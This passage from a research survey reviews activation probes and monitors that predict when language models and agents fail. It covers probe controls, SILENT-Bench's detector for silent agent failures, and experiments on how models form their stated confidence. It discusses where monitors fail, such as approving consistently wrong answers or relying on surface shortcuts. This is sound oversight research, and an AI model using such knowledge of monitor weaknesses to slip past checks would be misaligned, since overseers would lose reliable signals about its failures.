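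*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a strong signal on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that other work treats as a stress test in which the signal is weak. Its linear probes read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent and predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, far above a behavioural baseline, a random projection and a control with permuted labels. Step number could also explain this result, because an agent that fails often keeps going until it reaches its step limit. But the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer after all linear information about the step number was removed from the activations.

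The same probes reached 0.99 on types of household task left out of training, but 0.88 to 0.91 on two new collections of runs made with different random seeds. The drop suggests that part of the original score came from features particular to the first collection. Even 0.88 is high, but an agent may already be visibly stuck three steps before the end. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the behavioural baseline, and a classifier on the full text would be a more demanding baseline.

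Kaur and colleagues tested probes on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, using a Llama-2-7B agent that they had trained on expert demonstrations. They estimated each step's reward from sampled continuations, then labelled the step using conformal prediction, which compares its reward with those of steps already known to be successful or failing. They assigned a label only when the reward fitted just one of these groups, which limits labelling errors to 10% of each kind but also removes the ambiguous steps. They then trained a probe for each layer and step on the last token's activations.

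The probes' accuracy on ScienceWorld was 83% to 100% on tasks of the kind used in training and 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones. On ALFWorld it was 60% to 95%. Kaur and colleagues don't compare the probes with any baseline, not even always choosing the more common label. The test sets also seem small, since every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test examples per step. For some ScienceWorld probes, the paper reports 100% accuracy but an F1 score below 1, which is impossible.

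Probe accuracy was highest at step 2, at 100% on ScienceWorld and 95% on ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, the agent's first step only acknowledges its instructions, so step 2 is its first real move. This pattern fits a probe that reads the task better than one that recognises mistakes as they happen, which should improve as the run goes on. In a preliminary steering test, Kaur and colleagues added the difference between successful and failing activations at step 3, and this raised the agent's accuracy on ScienceWorld by 1.1%.

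### A settled agent may still be wrong

Activations can also show that an agent has settled on a course of action, which is not the same as being right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama-3.1-70B agent ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, which it answered by searching for documents. For each question, they measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of runs' activations at the same step. Questions whose runs had more similar activations at step 4 also had less variation in run length (correlation −0.35). The relationship also appeared in two other models and on another set of questions, but not on the hard HotpotQA questions.

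Shared evidence explains much of the correlation between activations and variation in length, because agents that read the same documents end up with similar activations and behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than the activations did (−0.63), and the correlation with activations disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for that text.

Similarity did not indicate correctness. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on those where it consistently gave a wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A monitor that took agreement among runs as a sign of success would therefore approve consistently wrong answers. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy raised similarity but did not improve accuracy. It also made run lengths 28% less variable than an irrelevant instruction of the same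 length did.

Linear probes trained to predict whether each run was correct had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.56. Mehta and Datta attribute these low scores to the mix of questions. The agent was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23, so only 13 had both right and wrong runs to compare. However, a probe that recognised how hard a question was should have done well on this kind of data, so these probes failed to recognise difficulty too. They may have had too little training data, with 100 questions and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

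### The missing comparison with the agent's own claim

None of these studies scores both a probe and the agent's final claim about whether it succeeded on the same runs, and such comparisons appear to be very rare or absent from the literature. The studies instead compare probes with baselines that use shuffled labels, token probabilities, run length and other visible features. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* has the agent write a confidence value with every action, but it defines confidence by what the agent states, without using a probe.

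AUROCs from different studies are a poor basis for comparing probes with what agents say. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents' estimates of whether their finished patches were correct had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, well below the probes' 0.73 to 0.83 on passing tests. But those estimates came from different models and ranked finished patches, while the probes ranked individual tokens, many of them produced before the agent had edited anything. Some of the gap would exist even if the agents' closing claims were as informative as their activations.

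A direct test is possible because Silva and colleagues released their runs and both models are open. At the end of each recorded run, a researcher could ask the model to state its confidence, save its activations at the same point, and compare how well the two rank attempts at the same task. The question would need to define success the same way the benchmark does. Bouchard and Chauhan, for instance, tell the model that partial completion, wrong arguments and skipped confirmations all count as failure. Otherwise, an agent could state high confidence because it had finished most of the task, and the benchmark would score an honest answer as overconfident.

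## Control experiments on what the probes read

A probe's score may come from task difficulty, run length, position in the run, the model's token confidence, the wording of the model's context, or the probe's capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Each explanation needs its own control, and a result that holds up under one control can fail under another.

### The probe's own capacity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can memorise, for probes that predict grammatical properties such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy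 on the random one. A probe with 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one, for example, has a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, a probe with low selectivity may have used something incidental instead of the property of interest.

In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used linear probes on their coding agents so that the probes themselves would add little predictive capacity.

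Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to the random control task. It gives "love" the same label everywhere, even though the word can be a noun or a verb, so the best solution is a lookup table, unlike in a real language task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This penalises a probe that needs many weights or examples to fit the labels.

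Success is a property of a whole run, so random labels for it can't be assigned by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them by position instead. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run recovers the answer. Copying activations from early in the chain recovers it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate and breaks any other link between activation and outcome. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

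The same control, shuffling labels only among steps at the same stage of the run, would suit the program-state probes of Silva and colleagues. They shuffled all the labels, which also removes the link between label and stage. Shuffling within stages would show how much of the original score came from recognising the stage.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Question difficulty is harder to control for because it predicts success so well. Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each, and a probe has learned only how hard each question is.

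| Question | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Probe's score for every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

The 15 correct and 15 wrong attempts make 225 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. The probe ranks 171 pairs correctly, ties 43 and ranks 11 incorrectly, so its pooled AUROC is (171 + 21.5)/225 = 0.86. The 43 ties are exactly the pairs from the same question, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. Another probe might have learned nothing about question difficulty but rank a correct attempt above a wrong one 74% of the time, whether or not they come from the same question. Its pooled AUROC would be lower, at 0.74, but unlike the first probe, it would help to choose between attempts at the same question.

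In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) made both comparisons on the same answers. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. It answered synthetic logic questions. In one question, the premises are that the engine hasn't started, that it isn't raining, and that it rains if the valve is not closed. The model has to judge whether "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown.

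In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read everything the model wrote before its final-answer line. Kirin then found that 56% of the parseable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. In earlier tests on GSM8K, many answers were labeled wrong only because they hit the token limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, but with 448 tokens, 94.2% of parseable answers were correct.

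The revised test uses activations from only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in answers that haven't stated a conclusion by that point. On 599 new questions, a probe on these activations had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. But proof depth and prompt length alone reached 0.686, so Kirin fixed an analysis in advance for 1,164 further questions. In this analysis, the baseline used six facts about each question, including proof depth and the number of rules. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, the activations 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, and whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the software breaks ties when it divides the questions into folds.

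Kirin also had to fix how the earlier experiments combined activations with visible features. Those experiments had compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of visible features together, which left the visible features with 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect the activation probe again. Any study that measures what activations add to a baseline can make this mistake, and it doesn't predictably favor either the activations or the baseline.

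In 73 held-out pairs of answers to the same question, the probe ranked the correct answer above the wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier that counts words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%. A trained classifier can therefore recover much of the signal from the text alone, even if token confidence doesn't capture it.

Kirin's later checks suggest that the probe may be detecting when the model rushes to a wrong conclusion. In 78% of the mixed pairs, the wrong answer commits to a conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. The result may not generalize, since the within-question figure was 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a sibling model, and neither interval excludes chance.

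### Adding activations to the visible signals

A probe can have a high AUROC on its own and still add very little to a predictor that already uses the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe adds on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model recalls the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer is wrong if the identifier doesn't exist. The other is a multiple-choice test.

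Their baseline combines five kinds of information: the answer's identity, its surface form, its text, signals from generation and repeated sampling, and the prompt. For the recall task, it also includes the model's explicit confidence. They trained a classifier on each kind, combined the scores in another classifier, and then added the score from a probe on the activations.

| Model | Task | Baseline AUROC | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
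|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The probes did best on their own in the recall task, but they added least to the baseline there. That baseline was near the maximum, partly because the training and test sets could share identifiers. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier reached 0.9826, which it could do by memorizing which identifiers are fake.

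The largest gain from activations shrinks when the baseline improves. Llama often explains its multiple-choice answer, but the original baseline used only the text of the chosen option. Including the full response lowered the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Removing the generation and sampling signals made the activations look more valuable, but the final predictor was worse.

The absolute gains also make the two tasks look less similar than they are, because a baseline of 0.989 leaves almost no room for improvement. On recall, the gains close 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect 1 for both models. On multiple choice, they close 16% and 17% once the baseline includes the full response. By this measure, the activations add a modest amount on both tasks.

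How much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for confidence depends heavily on the model. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes on 13 models from six families to predict the loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael computed the rank correlation between probe score and loss after controlling for the highest next-token probability and the length of the activation vector. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282. On average, they accounted for 57.7% of the raw signal.

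What remained was between 0.21 and 0.28 for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 0.313 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B it was about 0.09, below Carmichael's threshold of 0.15 for detecting a signal. In Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same data in the same way, it was near 0.10 for the three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 for the six other models. Carmichael followed one of those three runs over time, and found that the signal was present early in training and then disappeared.

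This supports the title's claim about architecture within Pythia, but less so elsewhere, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have a similar shape but very different results. Loss on Wikipedia text also doesn't directly measure wrong answers, but Carmichael applied the probes, without retraining, to question answering. When each signal flagged 20% of cases, the errors that the probes caught and confidence missed made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task.

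Llama 3.2 3B was one of the models with almost no remaining signal in that study, but it has the strongest signal in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). Kazei probed three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters at the last token of the prompt, before they answered factual questions. Many question sets mix easy facts with events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can score well by detecting a recent year. Kazei's set of 784 questions, ConfabQA, adds obscure facts from before that date, which the models often get wrong. The baselines use the question's words, length, year and subject, and a label for its expected difficulty.

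On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correctness was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline over all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on facts from before the training cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between folds. The comparison would slightly favor the probe even with no real signal, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline score is the best of only four baselines.

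On the established trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points ahead of the baseline. It kept about 81% of its margin when Kazei moved it between datasets without retraining, while the Qwen and Gemma probes collapsed. Parameter count doesn't explain the difference, because a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA.

The two Llama results can both be true. Kazei controlled for the question but not for output confidence, so the probe might be reading a signal that is also present in Llama's token probabilities. Carmichael controlled for confidence but predicted something else. An experiment on the same Llama answers, with both question features and output confidence in the baseline, would show whether the probe adds information beyond them.

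Kazei's probes did better at predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. They beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma, but only 2.2 on Llama. Kazei's explanation for the contrast is that the model itself produces a refusal, so the computation behind it must be somewhere in the activations, whereas whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the activations may not represent.

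### Length, steps and text in agent runs

The length of an agent's run may reflect both the task's difficulty and the agent's ability. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, a 2026 study of 19 coding agents, every agent ran longer on harder tasks, so longer runs were associated with failure. When the study compared agents on the 416 tasks that some of them solved and others didn't, longer runs were instead associated with success. That comparison holds the task fixed but not the agent, so the result may only mean that better agents work for longer.

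*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) introduces SILENT-Bench, which tests monitors against such shortcuts. It uses tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Advani studied, and determines the outcome from the final state of the database. A failure counts as silent if the agent misses the goal without crashing or returning an error code. The main collection has 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, of which 64 succeeded. Most failures are omissions, in which the agent stops early and hands the customer to a human.

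Their main detector is not a trained probe. It measures how far a run's activations are from those of successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. Before each of the agent's actions, they record the final-layer activation h at the last token of the prompt. From successful runs they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of its d = 4,096 values. The score for step t is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

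which is about 1 if the values are typically one standard deviation from their means. The score for the run is the highest z_t of any step. When they score a successful run, they leave it out of μ and σ.

| Signal | AUROC, all 660 runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
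| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The text embedding turns the agent's messages into a vector and measures its distance from the average vector of successful runs. The judge, a Mistral model, reads the transcript and estimates the probability of failure. It did no better than chance, probably because a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a run with an omission.

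The activation distance beat transcript length and the text embedding in tests that Naagarajan and Streif had specified in advance. Its lead over step count is less certain. The two are almost level on airline tasks, at 0.783 and 0.769, so the lead comes mainly from retail, where only 18 runs succeeded. Taking the highest score over all steps also gives long runs more chances to reach an extreme value. After Naagarajan and Streif used linear regression to remove the part of each score predicted by the logarithm of transcript length, the activation distance fell to 0.679 and the text embedding to 0.543. Step count predicted outcomes better than transcript length did, so correcting for it might lower the activation distance's score further.

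Even the 0.679 might partly reflect visible signs of failure, such as a tool's error message. Naagarajan and Streif therefore dropped failures with a tool error from a partly different pool of runs, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes. The activation distance had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), and the text embedding had an AUROC of 0.582, with an interval that includes chance. They call 0.624 the "honest headline" for failures with no surface signal. The two intervals overlap so much that it is unclear whether the activations predict failure better than the text on these runs.

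The text embedding did far better in an earlier collection of 165 runs, with an AUROC of 0.805. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer in those runs, and a local Qwen model played it in the 660 runs. To isolate the cause, Naagarajan and Streif kept the agent's settings fixed and changed only the customer. The text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation distance's went from 0.781 to 0.810. The agent's messages are replies to the customer, so a different customer changes what the agent writes in both good and bad runs. A text monitor can therefore look strong because one simulated customer happens to draw out distinctive wording when the agent gives up.

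The size of this effect is doubtful because the two collections contain only 21 and 13 successful runs. With the Qwen customer, the text embedding still had an AUROC of 0.745 on airline tasks alone, so most of the drop comes from retail or from mixing the domains. The activation distance wasn't stable on retail tasks either. Its AUROC there was 0.473 with the GPT-4o customer, based on only five successful runs, and 0.794 in the later collection. The pooled scores support the claim that only the text signal depends on the simulator, but the retail data are too limited to support a stronger claim.

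The benchmark's comparison of a trained probe with the activation distance is also unfair to the probe. On the 165 earlier runs, Naagarajan and Streif report an AUROC of 0.793 for a logistic regression on the activations and 0.842 for the distance. But they computed the 0.842 with each successful run included in its own reference. When they held each successful run out of its reference, the distance had an AUROC of 0.781, about equal to the probe's.

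Activations were not always better than transcript length on the other tasks. Naagarajan and Streif ran the same test on seven model-dataset pairs from GSM8K and FinQA (a set of financial questions), with a calculator as the tool. The activation distance beat the text embedding in six of the seven, but it beat length in only four, tied once and lost twice. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, length had an AUROC of 0.76 and the activation distance 0.65.

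A step's position matters most when a monitor has to identify where a run went wrong. On the retail tasks in the earlier collection, always picking the last step is right 96% of the time, while picking the step with the most unusual activation is right 12% of the time. The last-step rule does well because when an agent merely gives up, no action caused the failure, and the label defaults to the point where the agent stopped. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule was close to chance.

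Such a shortcut doesn't explain every result of this kind. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) locates the decisive step from the model's internal representation of each step. Always choosing the longest step was correct in 8% to 20% of cases, 9 to 32 percentage points below that method. The method still got 22% to 35% right after every representation was scaled to the same magnitude, so it uses the vector's direction as well as its magnitude.

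### Which results withstand which control

The table sets the controls against the main probe results on answers, code and agent runs.

| Control | Results that hold up | Results that weaken or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Silva and colleagues on program state; Carmichael on token loss | – |
| Length | Di Cicco on coding prompts (0.881 to 0.842) | Naagarajan and Streif on agent runs (0.787 to 0.679) |
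| Question features | Kazei on trivia with Llama 3.2 3B | Kazei on ConfabQA with Qwen3-1.7B; Kirin on logic (gain of 0.053, uncertain); Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues on trivia |
| Output confidence | Carmichael with Qwen2.5 and Mistral | Carmichael with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Combined output signals | Li, Ma and Wang on multiple choice | Li, Ma and Wang on recall (gain of 0.004 or less) |
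| A classifier on the text | Naagarajan and Streif on the 660 runs | Kirin on logic |
| Attempts at the same question or task | Gekhman and colleagues on facts; Campos and colleagues on code by gpt-oss-20b; Kirin on logic | Kirin on GSM8K; Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues on the first turns of agent runs |

Comparing attempts at the same question is the most direct test of whether a model has information about its own failure. Several probes on finished answers and programs pass this test. For agents, evidence from this test covers only the first ten turns, where the probes were close to chance. SILENT-Bench ran each task four times in its main collection, but its headline scores compare runs of different tasks, so its activation distance may still partly reflect which tasks the agent can't do.

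A probe that does no better than a text classifier can still reveal a gap between a model's reasoning and its stated confidence. If the first 48 tokens of reasoning already suggest that an answer will be wrong and the model then states 95% confidence, that confidence doesn't reflect the information in its reasoning. The probe's failure to beat the classifier rules out only the stronger claim that the information is in the activations but not in the text.

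## How a model computes the confidence it states

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about its answer, but not whether the model uses that information when it states a confidence such as 95%. Researchers test this by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the stated confidence.

### Ways of intervening

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answer to a trivia question. The researcher saves the activations, then replaces the answer's tokens with an uninformative average and runs the model again, and its confidence drops to 5%. Next, the researcher copies one saved activation, from one token at one layer, into this damaged run. If confidence rises to 27.5%, that activation has recovered a quarter of the loss:

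recovery = (patched − damaged) / (clean − damaged) = (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.25

The opposite test, mean ablation, replaces one activation in an otherwise normal run with its average over many questions. If the stated confidence changes, the model was relying on that activation.

Attention blocking traces how information moves between tokens. When a model processes a token, attention in each layer gives every earlier token a weight. Setting one of those weights to zero stops information from passing directly from that earlier token to the current one.

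Attribution estimates how much each part of the network contributes to an output, without testing the parts one by one. For each connection between two components, it multiplies the change in the first component's output between two prompts by the sensitivity of the final output to the second component's input. These scores are approximate, so researchers usually check the top-ranked components by ablating them.

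### The newline after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or forms an estimate as it processes the answer and retrieves it later. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a newline. Next came instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt ended with "Confidence:".

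The activations at the newline can't reflect the request that comes after it, because a token can draw only on earlier ones. If changing these activations shifts the stated confidence in a predictable direction, the model had already formed some estimate before the request.

To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average activation of 25 low-confidence answers from that of 25 high-confidence ones. Adding the vector at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the newline or at the last token before the answer had no effect.

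Patching gave a similar but more modest result. Restoring the newline's activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the next token. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the newline's activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, and copying in the other direction raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from copying between questions of similar confidence. The newline's activation therefore carries some information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

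Attention-blocking experiments suggest that confidence information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon. A short prompt asked for confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the newline changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers.

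The information can also take other routes. In the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the newline had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the more than a hundred tokens between them. Blocking every later token's access to the answer changed the stated class in 70% of cases. When only the newline kept its access, the class still changed in 40% of cases.

The newline played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Mistral's Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, was a partial exception. Patching and copying between questions again pointed to the newline, but ablating it had no more effect than ablating the next token. The model's reasoning text held similar information, especially near the end, so the model could probably retrieve it from there.

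### What the stored signal contains

Stated confidence reflects more than token confidence. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the newline activations explained a further 38%.

That extra variation may not be information about correctness. Token confidence separated Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The steering vector came only from questions that Gemma answered correctly, so it separates high from low confidence while holding correctness fixed.

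Probes could also decode correctness and confidence from tokens where steering and patching had no effect, including the one just after the newline. A reporting gap could therefore arise because a probe detects information that the network contains but does not use to produce the stated confidence.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested how much of the newline signal reaches the stated confidence. They showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then let it answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe on the newline predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which ones Gemma would reject, compared with 0.715 for the best predictor built from stated confidence and token confidence.

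This probe's 0.958 measures how well the activations predict the model's verdict, which is often mistaken, not how well they reveal the truth. The result does show that the stated confidence leaves out much of a judgement that the model gives when asked for a yes or no. Part of the gap between activations and stated confidence may therefore come from the form of the question.

On its second attempts, Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its outputs didn't predict which ones (AUROC 0.475), and the newline probe did somewhat better (0.614). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.568 for the outputs and 0.774 for the probe. So the activations hold some information about which errors the model can fix that its outputs don't convey, though only a little for Gemma.

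### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Poor calibration could come from parts of the network that raise confidence regardless of the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered factual questions and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt that replaced it with the correct answer.

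The researchers measured the model's preference for high numbers using logits, the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. They subtracted the average logit of numbers such as 0, 15 and 30 from the average for numbers such as 70, 85 and 99. They then selected the wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply reduced this preference, and used attribution to find the connections responsible.

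In Qwen, the highest-scoring components were nearly all feed-forward blocks (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in the last third of the network. In Llama, the highest-scoring components included two attention heads in the middle layers and several later feed-forward blocks. Mostly the same components scored highest on all three question sets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 1% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

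Subtracting an "overconfidence" vector from ten components then made the models much less overconfident. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The ECE fell less on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama.

These gains in calibration may not make the confidence more informative. When Zhao and colleagues increased the strength of the intervention on Llama from 0.5 to 0.6, the ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. This would happen if the confidence values clustered around the average success rate. A standard rescaling of the written numbers, fitted to labelled answers, reached an ECE of 0.008 on the same task without changing the network. The intervention is good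 evidence that these components raise stated confidence, but showing whether altering them helps users spot errors would require comparing AUROCs.

To learn what the components respond to, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements for Qwen's wrong answers. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and Qwen had answered "architect".

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference for high confidence | Top ten components shared with the original test |
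|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another wording of the true answer | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Every replacement, true or false, lowered the preference by a similar amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components express confidence in the answer the model gave and are largely insensitive to whether it is correct. Only three of the top ten components in a separate attribution for retrieving the fact were also among the confidence components.

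Their selection of questions weakens the conclusion. They kept the questions on which inserting the truth lowered confidence, which are those where the model failed to recognise the truth. When they ran the attribution on questions where inserting the truth raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same. Stated confidence can therefore respond to the truth on some questions, through other parts of the network. The overconfidence components seem to push confidence up alongside another signal that better distinguishes true answers from false ones.

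### Whether models act on their confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence is related to its decisions or is only a figure produced for the user. They did this by giving models the option not to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token confidence of the chosen option, recalibrated it on other questions, and asked for stated confidence in a separate prompt. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

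GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token confidence from the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. When its confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. Stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The stated number therefore reflects something that also shapes the decision to answer. The study left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions, so the result applies to models that abstain more often.

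Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma on 500 questions. Gemma abstained in 66.5% of cases when steered strongly towards low confidence, and in 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the effect suggests. The steering vector came from comparing prompts where the model strongly preferred a real option with prompts where it was close to abstaining, so it may encode the tendency to abstain as well as any confidence behind it. The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came through a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real ones. But that shift includes the probability of abstaining, so one would expect it to predict abstention.

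In another test, the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds but did not follow them precisely. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even when its token confidence was 80%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

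They also probed Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. These explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence, and most of the variation explained in each measure was independent of the other. The same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token confidence. (The paper reports 0.81 for Gemma's token confidence on its calibration questions and doesn't explain the difference.) The activations at this position therefore contained much more information about the confidence the model would express than about whether it was right.

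In the trivia experiments, the last token before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, and the signal appeared only after the answer. The multiple-choice format may explain the difference, because the model reads every candidate answer and can assess them before it chooses.

### The same information or a distorted copy

The evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence is just a rescaled copy of the information a correctness probe reads. A rescaled copy would rank answers as well as the probe does, and Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence did. The upward push that Zhao and colleagues found could produce this kind of rescaling. But a rescaled copy doesn't explain the newline experiments, in which stated confidence lost information about the model's own verdict, or a steering vector that changes confidence when correctness is fixed.

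Stated confidence is better explained by an internal assessment of the answer that correlates with correctness but is also influenced by unrelated factors, and that the model only partly expresses. None of these experiments altered the direction used by a correctness probe and measured the effect on stated confidence. That test, along with the angle between the probe's direction and the direction for stated confidence, would show how far the two overlap. Even if they overlapped completely, an inaccurate stated confidence would not necessarily be dishonest, since a model can have access to a signal without intending to hide it.

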